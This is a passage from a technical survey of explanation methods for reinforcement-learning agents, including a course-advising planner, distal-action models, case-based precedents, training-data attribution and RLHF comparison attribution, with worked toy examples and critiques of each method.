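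Nashed and colleagues also ran two studies with about 200 people each, using clips of a simulated self-driving car. In the first, participants saw seven explanations of each manoeuvre and ranked them by how well they would help someone understand the car. Causal explanations based on the current state or on future states ranked highest, followed by the non-causal method of Elizalde and colleagues. Next came causal explanations based on rewards or transition probabilities, and then Khan and colleagues' method and another non-causal one. In the second study, some participants imagined being passengers and others imagined being drivers who could take over. The two groups' ratings differed clearly only for explanations about future states.

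Nashed and colleagues conclude that people prefer causal explanations. This is true when both explanations use the same kind of information, but people preferred a non-causal explanation about the current state to causal ones about rewards. The subject of an explanation therefore seems to matter at least as much as the method. Length may also have affected people's preferences. In one example, the non-causal explanation for moving right is that the car was in the left lane, while the causal one adds that a collision was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. Action influence models were not among the seven, so we cannot tell from the study whether people would rather hear what caused a decision or what the action will cause.

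## Which later actions the choice makes worthwhile

The causal chain from Programming to core credit includes the decision to take Algorithms next. An explanation that names this decision also shows the student what the first course is for. Few methods produce such explanations. Among 31 works that explain an action by its expected outcomes, Saulières lists only one, the course adviser from the University of Kentucky, that does so by pointing to future actions. The follow-up by Madumal and colleagues also names a later action, but Saulières groups it with the causal models.

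### The Kentucky course adviser

Dodson and colleagues' adviser uses an MDP with about 2,400 states. The variables are the student's high school average and the grades in six courses, and each action is taking one course. A good grade earns a reward of 4, a pass 2 and a failure 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the planner looks ten steps ahead. The model represents prerequisites only through the probabilities, by making a student who skips one almost certain to fail the next course.

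One of the six courses, Calculus II, earns no reward. Dodson and colleagues included it because students who take it tend to do better in Discrete Mathematics and Algorithm Design, and they wanted to make sure their method could explain a course whose only benefit is to other courses. A reward difference explanation would show higher expected grades in those two courses, but it wouldn't show that the student has to take them to benefit from calculus.

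The method looks at pairs of actions. It computes the value of taking $a_1$ now and $a_2$ next, whatever the policy recommends, and following the policy after that:

$$V_2^\pi(s,a_1,a_2) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_1)\Bigl[R(s') + \gamma \sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s',a_2)\,V^\pi(s'')\Bigr]$$

Rewards here belong to states, so $R(s)$ is the same for every pair. The adviser then keeps the next action $a$ fixed and compares the recommended first action $\pi(s)$ with an alternative $a_i$. Dodson and colleagues call the result an action factored differential value (AFDV):

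$$\Delta(s,a_i,a) = V_2^\pi(s,\pi(s),a) - V_2^\pi(s,a_i,a)$$

In the course example, the pair values are simply the totals of the four routes:

| Next course | After Programming | After Statistics | AFDV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| Data Analysis | 7 | 8.8 | −1.8 |

Taking Programming first raises the value of Algorithms by 3 and lowers the value of Data Analysis by 1.8. With $n$ actions there are $n^2$ pairs to evaluate, and the adviser can do this quickly enough to answer while the student waits. For very large problems, Dodson and colleagues suggest computing the values in advance.

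### From AFDVs to a sentence

A student with six courses to choose from would face a long table of AFDVs, so the adviser has to select a few. For each next action, it counts the alternatives that would have been better preparation:

$$x(a) = \bigl|\{\,i : \Delta(s,a_i,a) < 0\,\}\bigr|$$

The explanation includes the next actions with the lowest count. In the example, the count is 0 for Algorithms and 1 for Data Analysis, so the student reads that Programming "will best prepare you for" Algorithms. A separate file supplies the course names and the wording, so the calculation does not depend on the subject.

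The adviser can add a second sentence with the next-lowest count. In an example from Dodson and colleagues, the recommended course best prepares the student for Software Engineering and Discrete Mathematics, which have a count of 0, and "additionally" prepares them for Algorithm Design, which has a count of 1. That wording is reasonable when there are many alternatives. With only two first courses, a count of 1 means that the recommended course is the worse preparation, yet the adviser would tell our student that Programming also prepares them for Data Analysis. A designer should leave out the second sentence in such cases.

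The count also does not reflect the size of the differences. A next course that gains 0.01 from the recommendation appears in the sentence in the same way as one that gains 3, and even a tie counts as "best".

The sentence about Algorithms is true, but it omits Data Analysis. Choosing Programming lowers the chance of passing Data Analysis from 0.6 to 0.5, so a student who already intends to take that course should choose Statistics. The omission also makes the decision look easier than it is, because a student who took Statistics would switch to Data Analysis and almost close the gap of 3.

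The AFDVs alone don't determine which first course is better. If Data Analysis left free time worth 2.5 instead of 2, both routes that end in it would gain 0.5. The AFDVs would still be +3 and −1.8, but Statistics would be worth 9.3 and Programming 9. An AFDV compares the same next course after two different first courses, but the decision also depends on how the two next courses compare with each other. I would therefore want the sentence to include the other route: Programming is better if you go on to Algorithms, and Statistics is nearly as good overall if you go on to Data Analysis.

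### What counts as preparation

The formula includes the reward from the first step, so it measures more than whether the first course makes the next one go better, which is what "prepare" suggests. Suppose Programming left free time worth 3 in term 1 instead of 1. Programming followed by Data Analysis would then be worth 9, against 8.8 for Statistics followed by Data Analysis. The AFDV would be positive, and the student would read that Programming best prepares them for Data Analysis, although it still lowers their chance of passing. Subtracting the first-step reward would solve this. With the original numbers, the corrected differences are +4 for Algorithms and −0.8 for Data Analysis.

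A second difficulty arises when the result of the first course is uncertain. In the toy problem, the student knows exactly where each first course leads, so the course they will take next always has a count of 0. This is because Programming followed by its best next course is worth the full Q-value of Programming, and no other first course can beat that, whatever follows it. The count is no longer guaranteed to be 0 when the best next course depends on how the first one went.

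A hypothetical taster course leaves no free time but reveals whether the student is suited to Algorithms or Data Analysis, which are equally likely. The right course is then worth 10 and the wrong one 2. The taster is worth 10, more than Programming or Statistics, because the student can wait for the result before choosing. But the formula fixes the next course in advance, and either course is worth only 6 on average after the taster. Algorithms has the lowest count, 1, so the student would read that the taster best prepares them for Algorithms, even though Programming prepares them for it better by 3.

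Dodson and colleagues acknowledge that every count can be above zero. In rare, "pathological" problems where the method fails to single out the best action, their adviser instead states that the action has the greatest expected reward. That would be the better answer here, although it is not unusual for the grade in one course to decide what to take next.

They also limit their claim that the method works in any domain to domains without negative rewards, since gains and losses might otherwise cancel within the two steps. This restriction is sensible but doesn't rule out cancellation. If the chance of passing Algorithms after Statistics were 0.7, Programming would gain 1 in expected credit and lose 1 in free time, so the AFDV would be 0 even though no reward was negative.

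### Benefits beyond the next step

Dodson and colleagues have a psychological reason for stopping at the next action. An MDP discounts exponentially, so each further step reduces a reward by the same factor. People tend to discount hyperbolically, marking a reward down steeply for the first delay and less for each later one. A common formula divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + kt$. With $k = 1$, a reward next term counts for half its value and one in two terms for a third. They want to address this difference by explaining a long-term plan through its short-term gains.

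The calculation is still long-term, however. The term $V^\pi(s'')$ includes every reward after the second action, discounted exponentially, and the sentence attributes all of that value to the next course. Suppose the student had to take Art History between the two courses, and Art History were worth the same whatever came before it. Programming, Art History and Algorithms would together be worth 0.2 more than Statistics, Art History and Data Analysis. The AFDV for Art History would be +0.2, and the student would read that Programming best prepares them for Art History.

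Mattei, Dodson and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from Development of a Software Tool to Support Academic Advising* that about half of the students they surveyed like an advisor to explain how a course will prepare them for future courses. The students also wanted to know which chains of dependent courses a choice begins, and what it prepares them for indirectly. The original sentence covers only the first link in such a chain, but repeating the AFDV calculation one term at a time could uncover the rest.

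### Future actions in people's own explanations

In what psychologists call an opportunity chain, A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on a road, the water freezes overnight, and a driver skids on the ice and crashes. The storm made the crash possible but was not enough to cause it. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal and colleagues apply this idea to an agent's future. They call B the distal action, a later action that depends on the current one.

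The researchers first checked whether people explain agents in this way. Thirty participants watched agents play StarCraft II. A third saw no explanations, a third saw explanations of Khan and colleagues' type, and a third saw causal ones. In each of eight further rounds, the participants predicted the agent's next action and wrote their own explanation of its behaviour. The researchers then labelled the concepts in these 240 explanations.

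Participants mentioned the agent's actions and the features of its situation most often, followed by time. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers. Even participants who had seen no explanations used causal language, so they had not simply copied it.

The study by Madumal and colleagues supports the claim that people readily mention later actions when they explain games like StarCraft. It does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that the explanations predominantly referred to a future action that depended on the current one. Their label for time also covers phrases such as training marines "right away", and the participants had just predicted what the agent would do next, which probably turned their attention to the future. StarCraft also has strict prerequisites, so it is hard to describe a sensible plan without mentioning what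 comes later.

### Predicting the later action

The distal model is for model-free agents, so it cannot calculate AFDVs from transition probabilities. It combines three parts:

1. A small decision tree imitates the agent. Madumal and colleagues train it on the states and actions that they recorded while the agent was learning, and allow it only as many leaves as there are actions.
2. A recurrent neural network, a type of network that reads sequences, predicts the distal action from the agent's recent states and actions.
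3. A hand-drawn action influence graph supplies the goals and filters out reasons that have no causal connection to the action.

To explain an action, the program follows the tree from its root to the action's leaf and collects the variables tested along that path. It keeps those on the action's causal chain, then adds the rewards at the end of the chain. In one example, according to the tree, the agent builds a supply depot because it has four army units and one barracks. Barracks are not on the depot's chain, so the explanation mentions only the army units and the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

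This filter makes the explanation more sensible, but not necessarily more faithful. The tree did use the number of barracks. If the agent had learned to rely on an irrelevant variable, such as the colour of the map, the filter would remove the reason a designer needs to see.

For "why not?" questions, the program moves a variable just past the tree's threshold and checks whether the tree now chooses the other action. Suppose the agent has three barracks and the threshold is two. Lowering the number of barracks to 1.99 makes the tree choose to build barracks, so the explanation contrasts three with 1.99. Unlike the contrasting values in the earlier action influence models, this one has a clear origin in the tree's threshold.

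The last step adds the distal action if it is also on the causal chain. The agent trains marines instead of building barracks because it has fewer army units than it needs and marines enable it to attack. For Programming, the sentence would be "Take Programming to enable you to take Algorithms, because the goal is to earn core credit."

This small tree predicted the agent's actions better than the structural equations did. Madumal and colleagues also trained trees of unlimited size. The small trees were never more than four percentage points worse than these, and in StarCraft the small tree was 11 points better. In CartPole, a tree with two leaves can test only one condition, but this was enough to predict nearly all of the agent's actions.

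These figures cover only the tree. Madumal and colleagues report no separate accuracy for the recurrent network, although its prediction distinguishes a distal explanation from an ordinary causal one. The model also still depends on a hand-drawn graph, which they concede may be infeasible in larger domains.

### What comes next and what benefits

Madumal and colleagues define the distal action as the one that depends most on the current action. But they train the network to predict the next action on the causal chain, which measures order rather than dependence. An AFDV measures how much the value of the later action changes. Both methods select Algorithms in the original course example, but small changes to the example lead them to select different actions.

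If the chance of passing Algorithms after Statistics were 0.65 instead of 0.4, the AFDV for Algorithms would fall from 3 to 0.5, so Programming would matter much less as preparation. The agent would still take Programming and then Algorithms, so the network's prediction should not change, because the network learns from the agent's behaviour.

Suppose term 2 has a third course, Game Design, with credit worth 5. The chance of passing it is 0.9 after Programming and 0.1 after Statistics. Its AFDV is 3, the same as for Algorithms, so the Kentucky adviser would name both courses. The agent never takes Game Design, because its expected value is 4.5 and that of Algorithms is 8. Game Design therefore contributes nothing to the Q-value of 9, and a correct prediction would leave it out. A student who might change their mind could still want to know about it.

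The distal model also does better than the AFDV when Art History comes between Programming and Algorithms. Art History is not on the causal chain from Programming to core credit, so the network is trained to predict the next action on that chain, Algorithms. Its explanation can therefore include a benefit two terms away, which the AFDV wrongly attributes to Art History. This depends on the designer having drawn the causal chain correctly.

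### Taking the later action away

A more direct test of whether an action serves a later one is to forbid the later one and plan again. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much less likely the first action becomes:

$$\text{link} = \pi(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{blocked}}(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{blocked}}$ is the policy that the planner chooses when it cannot take the later action. In the main example, an agent in a maze makes a detour to pick up a key that opens a door to a shortcut. If the researchers block the door, the agent no longer fetches the key, so the decision to fetch the key is linked to the decision to go through the door. The decisions to fetch two keys are linked to each other if one door needs both keys, but not if each key opens a separate door.

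In the course example, the link between Programming and Algorithms is 1. Without Algorithms, Programming is worth 7 and Statistics 8.8, so the planner switches to Statistics. Blocking Data Analysis changes nothing, and its link to Programming is 0.

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez also show that observing an agent's actions is not enough to determine whether its decisions are linked. They construct two agents that behave identically. The first accepts a reward of 0.5 instead of 1 to reach a state where it can earn 2.5. The second earns 1.5 for each of the same two actions and would take the first action even if it did not lead to the second. Only the first agent's decisions are linked, but a network given only their actions cannot distinguish the two agents.

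The test should block the later action after every possible first choice. Suppose Programming left free time worth 3 and the chance of passing Algorithms were 0.8 after either first course. Programming would then be the better choice only because of the free time. If we block Algorithms only for students who took Programming, the value of that route falls to 9. Statistics followed by Algorithms is worth 10, so the planner switches and the link is 1, although Programming gives no advantage in Algorithms. If we block Algorithms for everyone, Programming is still better, by 9 to 8.8, and the link is correctly 0.

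Links matter because people often follow only part of a plan. A student who takes Programming and then avoids Algorithms ends up with 7, which is worse than ignoring the advice and taking Statistics and Data Analysis. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez tested this problem in 100 randomly generated environments, where shortcuts opened only after certain preparations. When a simulated user picked freely from the recommendations, the worst outcomes tended to be worse than with no advice. Presenting all the recommendations as a single package was safe, but brought large gains only if the user accepted many changes. Grouping only the linked recommendations was also safe, and it helped even users who wanted to change only a little.

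Replanning is easy with a model, but a model-free agent would generally need retraining for each blocked action. The score can also miss a first action that enables several good alternatives, as Hüyük and Doshi-Velez point out. If the chance of passing Data Analysis after Programming were 0.75, Data Analysis would be worth as much as Algorithms. Blocking either course would leave the other available, so both links would be 0, even though Programming is worth taking only because of what follows it. The AFDVs would be +3 and +0.2, and the Kentucky adviser would name both courses.

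## How similar past cases turned out

The explanations so far describe what the agent expects to happen, or what would happen in its model. A student may care more about what happened to earlier students who faced the same choice. Case-based explanation presents precedents from a case base, which stores past situations, the actions taken in them and the results. These cases are real and can be understood without knowledge of MDPs, but it is easy to conclude too much from them.

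### One precedent or a statistic

A system can show the student a few past cases that closely match the present one, or it can pool many cases and report how often they turned out well. Matching needs a measure of similarity. A common one compares a past case $X$ with the present case $Q$ on each attribute and takes a weighted average:

$$\text{sim}(X,Q) = \frac{\sum_a w_a\,\text{sim}_a(X,Q)}{\sum_a w_a}$$

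For a named attribute, such as the last course taken, $\text{sim}_a$ is 1 if the cases agree and 0 otherwise. For a numeric attribute, it is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the cases to the attribute's range. Suppose our student has a grade average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two past students took the same last course, one with an average of 2.8 and the other with 3.6. If the two attributes have equal weight, both past students have a similarity of 0.95 to ours.

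Suppose a student has an average of 3.2, and two past students with averages of 2.8 and 3.6 both passed Algorithms. The weaker student is the better precedent, because if someone with 2.8 passed, a student with 3.2 should expect to do at least as well. The pass by the student with 3.6 doesn't support that conclusion. Arguing from a weaker case to a stronger one is called a fortiori argument, and *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham, 2004) uses it in a system called KLEF. In the 2009 version of the work, Cunningham and Nugent object to the older practice of simply showing the nearest case and want systems to choose cases for their usefulness as explanations.

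The argument assumes that a higher average never hurts, which is reasonable here. It also assumes that the attributes determine the outcome, but in an MDP a weak student may have passed by luck. If each weak student has a 30 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one in a dozen passes is almost 99 per cent. A system that searches for an encouraging precedent will therefore nearly always find one.

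### The Kentucky case base

The Kentucky adviser pools cases drawn from 2,693 grades in six courses, earned by 955 students who began their studies between 2001 and 2004. Each case consists of a student's grade in one course and their grade in a later course. For example, an A in Introductory Programming followed by a B in Program Design is one case. If the same student also took Calculus II after Introductory Programming, those two grades form another case.

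Dodson and colleagues did not have enough data to match whole transcripts. They had only about one recorded grade per state of their MDP, and some states had few cases or none.

The module supports a recommendation in four steps:

1. Find the variables that the recommended action affects. Taking Program Design affects only the grade in Program Design.
2. Compute the distribution of that grade over all past students who took the course.
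3. Compute the same distribution for past students who share an earlier grade with the present student.
4. Keep the groups in which a rewarding grade is more common than it is overall, starting with the best.

Dodson and colleagues illustrate this with a student who has good grades in Introductory Programming and Calculus II:

| Past students who took Program Design | Number | Good | Fair | Poor | Share with a good grade |
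|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good grade in Introductory Programming | 200 | 130 | 40 | 30 | 65% |
| Good grade in Calculus II | 150 | 100 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| All | 650 | 300 | 250 | 100 | 46% |

The student reads that with an A or B in either earlier course, "you are more likely to receive" an A or B in Program Design. The wording would be the same if the shares were 47 and 46 per cent. The comparison also understates the difference, because the 650 students include the 200. Of the other 450, only 170 (38 per cent) earned a good grade.

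A student who mainly fears failing learns nothing from the sentence, because the share of poor grades is 15 per cent both among the 200 students and overall. The adviser's designer decides which grades count as rewarding and can change this in a settings file. If a fair grade also counted, the share of rewarding grades would be 85 per cent for both groups, and the earlier programming grade would hardly matter.

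The method's formal description conditions on all of the student's other variables at once, but the example uses one earlier grade at a time. So neither 65 nor 67 per cent is the chance for a student who did well in both courses, and combining the two favourable groups doesn't give that chance either.

Dodson and colleagues like pooling partly because the system can pick the most convincing statistics. But small groups differ by chance, so the system may pick a difference that means nothing. Suppose a student has five earlier grades, none of which has any bearing on the next course. If the group for each grade is equally likely to fall above or below the overall share, independently of the others, at least one will look favourable 97 per cent of the time. Requiring a minimum group size and a minimum difference would remove most of these false reasons.

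### Likely to succeed, or better than the alternative?

The Kentucky statistic compares only students who took the recommended course. It can show that the present student is likely to do well in Program Design. However, it does not explain why the student should choose that course over Discrete Mathematics, because it includes no data on Discrete Mathematics, where the same good grades might help even more.

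In the toy example, an adviser could recommend either first course and support it with a true statistic from the pooled cases. Students who took Programming have passed Algorithms more often, and students who took Statistics have passed Data Analysis more often.

A fair comparison of the two first courses should count everything the student values and use past students who followed the same plan, because results also depend on which course students took next. If half of each group went on to Algorithms and half to Data Analysis, Programming would average 8 and Statistics 7.4. Both averages are well below the courses' Q-values, which assume that students take the better second course.

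### When stronger students choose Programming

Even a direct comparison can mislead. Suppose strong students pass Algorithms 90 per cent of the time and weak students 30 per cent, whatever they took before. Five sixths of those who took Programming are strong, but only one sixth of those who took Statistics. The pass rates in the records are then

$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.3 = 0.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.9 + \tfrac{5}{6}\times 0.3 = 0.4$$

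These are the chances in the toy model, although Programming has no effect. A third factor, here the student's ability, influences both the choice and the result, which statisticians call confounding.

If the chances for Data Analysis stay the same, a strong student's best plan is worth 10 after Programming and 11 after Statistics, while a weak student's is worth 7 and 8.8. Both kinds of student should take Statistics, but a planner that used the recorded pass rates would recommend Programming, and the precedents would seem to confirm its advice. The Kentucky planner also takes its probabilities from the university's past course data, so its case base is a poor independent check on them.

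The standard remedy is to compare like with like. Within each group of students $z$, we compute the pass rate after each course, and then average the groups in the same proportions for both courses:

$$P(\text{pass after course } a) = \sum_z P(\text{pass} \mid a, z)\,P(z)$$

If half of all students are strong, the result is 60 per cent for both courses, and the false advantage disappears.

This requires a record of each student's ability. The high school average in the Kentucky MDP would help, but it has only three levels, and students on the same level still differ in motivation. If a popular course fills its places by lottery, comparing the winners with the losers avoids the problem. Without such data, an honest explanation would include the caveat that stronger students may simply prefer Programming.

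Splitting the data also leaves fewer precedents in each group. With 60 students on each route, only ten of those who took Statistics are strong, and the standard error of their pass rate is about 9 percentage points. Unusual students have even fewer precedents, though they may have the most reason to question standard advice. If four out of five similar students passed, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 28 to 99 per cent. The adviser should give the number of cases beside the percentage and, when that number is too small, either use a broader group or offer no precedent.

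### A case that resembles yours and a case that shaped the policy

A past student can closely resemble the present one without having influenced the recommendation. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) explain black-box systems, whose inner workings people cannot inspect, with past cases. A similar case may help a person judge such a system's answer even if the system never used that case.

Whether a case shaped the policy depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the 0.8 in the toy model comes from 100 students who took Programming and then Algorithms, 80 of whom passed. Removing one who passed lowers the estimated value of Programming by 0.02, and removing one who failed raises it by 0.08. Neither changes the recommendation. The recommendation changes to Statistics only when ten passes are removed, which lowers the estimated pass rate to 70 out of 90, or 0.778. Removing any ten passes has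 this effect, even if those students have nothing else in common with the student asking.

Even the agent's own history can be used to explain a decision it did not influence. For example, Cruz and colleagues use success counts from the robot's own training attempts. *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (2022) extends these counts to the subtasks of a larger task. But the robot chooses by its Q-values, and the success counts serve only to explain. Several other methods try to find the experiences that did influence the decision.

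### Which patients an estimate depends on

Hospitals cannot let an untested policy treat patients just to see how well it does. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates a policy's value from records of what doctors did. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for the records on which such an estimate depends most. A transition is one recorded step. Its relative influence is the change in the estimated value $\hat v$ when that transition $j$ is missing:

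$$\tilde I_j = \frac{|\hat v_{-j} - \hat v|}{|\hat v|}$$

Recomputing the estimate with each transition removed would take too long, so the researchers derive exact formulas for several types of estimator. Their main experiments use an estimator that values each state and action by averaging over similar recorded ones. With this estimator, a transition has a large influence if it has few neighbours, the policy would take the same action, and it leads to unusual rewards.

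The method flags every transition whose influence on the estimate is above 5 per cent. If there are none, the estimate appears reliable. Otherwise, an expert checks whether the flagged transitions are typical. If one of them leads to a state where the records contain nothing similar to the policy's next action, nobody can evaluate the policy from these data.

A cancer simulator made it possible to compare the estimates with the true values. In a case with plenty of data, the method flagged nothing and the error was below 1 per cent. In a case with less data, it found an influential sequence that led to a dead end, and the error was 38 per cent. In two other cases, it flagged transitions for an expert to review. In one, these transitions showed typical responses to treatment, and the error was 8 per cent. In the other, they were extreme outliers, and the error was 23 per cent.

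They also tested the method on 346 intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It flagged six of the 6,863 transitions as influential. In one, which had an influence of 29 per cent, a patient's blood pressure dropped sharply but nobody treated it. An intensive-care doctor saw that the patient was alert and otherwise stable, and judged that the reading was probably an error or a harmless dip. In another, treatment seemed to come too late, which the doctor put down to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected the two records, neither was still influential.

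How much a patient history influences the estimate depends on the estimator as well as the data. With three other estimators, the five most influential histories in the same simulated data were different each time. The method explains an estimate of how good a policy is, not why the policy chose an action.

Gottesman and colleagues warn that evaluation can fail in ways their check does not detect, and the toy example shows one of them. None of the 100 students influences the value of Programming by even 1 per cent, so the check would not flag a problem even if Programming appeared beneficial only because strong students chose it.

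The policy in the intensive-care test recommends whatever doctors did most often for the 50 most similar patients in a separate set of records. This case is unusual because the recommendation itself comes from the treatment of similar patients.

### Retraining without part of the data

To explain a single decision, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, look for the smallest set of past trajectories without which the agent would act differently. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. Their agents learn offline, from a fixed set of such records. Testing every possible subset is out of the question, so they work with groups:

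1. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups trajectories with similar numbers.
3. The method also summarises the whole dataset, and the dataset without each cluster, as a list of numbers.
4. It trains a new agent without each cluster, keeping everything else the same.
5. For the decision in question, it finds the clusters whose removal changes the action most. Among these, it names the one whose removal changes the dataset's summary least.

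A person then sees three trajectories from that cluster. In a small grid world with 60 trajectories, the method attributed one move to the right partly to trajectories far from the agent's position. Trajectories can influence a decision without resembling the current situation, because experience elsewhere can teach the agent where a route leads. Only three of the ten clusters received any attributions, mostly those about reaching goals and avoiding lava.

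The results for the game Seaquest are harder to interpret. Removing any one of the eight trajectory clusters changed the action in roughly 90 to 94 per cent of states, compared with 2 to 14 per cent in the grid world. If almost every action changes whichever cluster is removed, a change is weak evidence of what the agent learned from that cluster. Removing random trajectories instead would be a useful control. If that also changed about 90 per cent of actions, the method would mostly be measuring how unstable the training is.

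Deshmukh and colleagues also report that the original agent's estimated value matches or exceeds that of every retrained agent. Their Seaquest figures contradict this, where the original scores 86.0 and two retrained agents score 87.3 and 89.2. A reproducibility study by Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, only partly confirmed the original claims, and its results varied between environments.

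Removing one cluster at a time can also overlook experience that matters. Suppose two cohorts of students each show an 80 per cent pass rate after Programming. If either cohort is removed, the other still supports the same recommendation, so neither seems to matter. Whole trajectories may be too coarse for explaining individual actions. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a long trajectory can contain several behaviours, so they attribute actions to shorter segments.

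When an agent learns by acting, its early experience affects which experience it collects later, so deleting one episode from the finished record does not reproduce the history the agent would have had without it. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) develops data attribution for agents that learn this way.

### Memories the agent consults

Retraining is unnecessary if the agent looks up its memories when it acts. Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, combine a neural network with a small memory. The memory stores states that the network is bad at evaluating, along with a value for each. The agent's estimate is a weighted average of the two:

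$$V = \beta\,V_{\text{memory}} + (1-\beta)\,V_{\text{network}}$$

The weight $\beta$ approaches 1 as the current state gets closer to a stored one. To produce an explanation, the trained agent performs the task once and lists each memory it uses, with the action it took. If it uses a memory several times, it lists only the use with the largest weight. It leaves out memories with a weight below 0.5. The resulting short list of situations and actions outlines how to solve the task.

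In two grid worlds, new agents given a fully trained agent's list solved the task in about 250 episodes, much faster than agents without one. Lists from earlier in training also sped up learning at first, but often left the new agents with worse final results. A random selection from the memories used was nearly as good in the grid worlds. It was much worse in a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, so choosing memories by weight matters more there.

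Here a memory counts because it resembles the current state, and it directly affects the value the agent computes. It may not have changed the decision, though, since the network alone might have chosen the same action. To find out, one could set $\beta$ to 0 at that moment and check whether the action changes. The lists also include the states where the network made large errors, which a person might not find important.

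### The human comparisons behind a chatbot's answer

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. In MDP terms, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains a bad response by finding human comparisons that may have led to it.

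The reward model turns each prompt $x$ and response $y$ into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$, and the score is a weighted sum of these. Each comparison $i$ contributes the features of the preferred response $y_i^w$ minus those of the rejected one $y_i^l$. The method looks for nearby comparisons that can be mixed to give the features of the bad response $\bar y$ to the prompt $\bar x$:

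$$\phi(\bar x,\bar y) = \sum_i \omega_i\bigl[\phi(x_i,y_i^w) - \phi(x_i,y_i^l)\bigr], \qquad \omega_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

If no mixture matches exactly, the method replaces the left-hand side with the closest point that a mixture can produce. It then adds comparisons one by one, nearest first, until a mixture fits.

In one example, a user with a job interview at a coffee shop wants to look professional, and the model suggests soft leggings or high-rise jeans. One of the comparisons found is about comfortable casual trousers, and its preferred answer recommends leggings, which is good advice for that question but bad advice for an interview.

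Liu and colleagues then made the reward model unlearn the comparisons behind all the bad responses, which made up about 2 per cent of its training data. They retrained the language model on the prompts that had gone wrong, while keeping it close to its old behaviour on the others. Automated judges preferred the new model's responses to those failed prompts 69 to 81 per cent of the time. Without the restriction on the other prompts, the new model usually lost to the old one across the full set of 500 prompts.

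The researchers take the improvement as evidence that the explanations are faithful. I think it is weak evidence, because the new model also received extra training on the prompts where it had failed. Unlearning an equal number of random comparisons, with the same extra training, would show how much the choice of comparisons contributes.

An exact match between features also doesn't show that the comparisons caused the bad response's score. When a mixture of the comparisons' feature differences matches the response's features, the response's score equals the same mixture of their score differences. This is true for any weights on the features, including random ones, so it would hold even if the comparisons had played no part in setting the weights. The match therefore shows only that the comparisons resemble the response in the features the model uses. Only removing them and training the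 model again could show that they caused the score.

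## Whether an explanation must prove the choice, reflect the agent or persuade the listener

Retraining could show whether a human comparison caused a chatbot's bad answer, but this matters only if an explanation has to report causes, which researchers dispute. Khan and colleagues want an explanation to prove that the action is the best one in the model. Juozapaitis and colleagues want it to contain the numbers the agent used. Dodson and colleagues want it to convince the user to follow the advice. One explanation can do all three if the model is correct and the listener is patient, but the differences matter when the agent is wrong or the listener has doubts.

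### Proof and the agent's own numbers

A minimal sufficient explanation (MSE) exists only for an action that is optimal in the model, because no selection of terms can add up to more than the action's value. Khan and colleagues value this guarantee mostly for designers who are debugging a model. They care more about brevity for users, and would relax either the guarantee or the brevity to suit the audience.

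Juozapaitis and colleagues object that the proof assigns worst-case values to the terms it omits, although the agent never considered those values. Their shortened explanation, the MSX, uses what the agent "actually predicted", because the agent's preferences depend on those predictions. An MSX is also a proof, but only that the agent ranks one action above another, not that the ranking is right.

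For a planner with exact Q-values, both standards use the same numbers. For an agent that learns from experience, the numbers can differ. Suppose an agent has learned that Programming leads to 7.5 in core credit instead of 8. It therefore values Programming at 8.5 and recommends Statistics, which it values at 8.8. Khan and colleagues' method, applied to the correct model, cannot justify this recommendation. The reward difference explanation (RDX) can still show how the agent arrived at it. Compared with Programming, Statistics gains 4.8 in elective credit and 3 in free time but loses 7.5 in core credit. A designer who knows that the last figure should be 0.8 × 10, or 8, can identify the error.

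Even "the agent's own numbers" is ambiguous, because the numbers can accurately show why the agent chose an action and still wrongly predict what it will collect. Juozapaitis and colleagues criticise HRA because its component values do not match what its policy goes on to collect. But those values did determine its actions, which is why the imaginary gold in the Cliffworld bar chart helped to find the fault.

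### The most convincing true statement

Dodson and colleagues call their adviser's output an argument rather than an explanation, a distinction they take from a textbook by Moore and Parker. In an explanation, both sides already accept that a statement is true and discuss why, whereas in an argument one side still has to convince the other. If a student doubts that Programming is the better course, the adviser has to argue that it is.

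The adviser therefore follows a "most convincing" rule, under which it should choose the true statements and wording that will influence its users most. Dodson and colleagues contrast this with Khan and colleagues' "most coverage" rule, which accounts for a minimum amount of the expected reward. That label is a little unfair, since an MSE stops as soon as it shows that the chosen action beats the runner-up, however little of the total reward it has covered.

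The case for persuasion is that people often ignore good advice from computers. Dodson and colleagues cite research in which distrust and misunderstanding were among the most common reasons. They accept that coverage is mathematically sound and convinces people who understand probabilistic planning, but they suspect it convinces the average person less. They planned to compare the two rules in a study with students and advisers, but had not run it when they published in 2011.

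They also replace most probabilities with words, because people reason badly with probabilities and may dislike hearing that their chance of success is fixed in advance:

| Chance | Phrase |
|---|---|
| above 0.95 | nearly certain (optional) |
| above 0.8 | very likely |
| above 0.5 | likely |
| below 0.5 | unlikely |
| below 0.2 | very unlikely |
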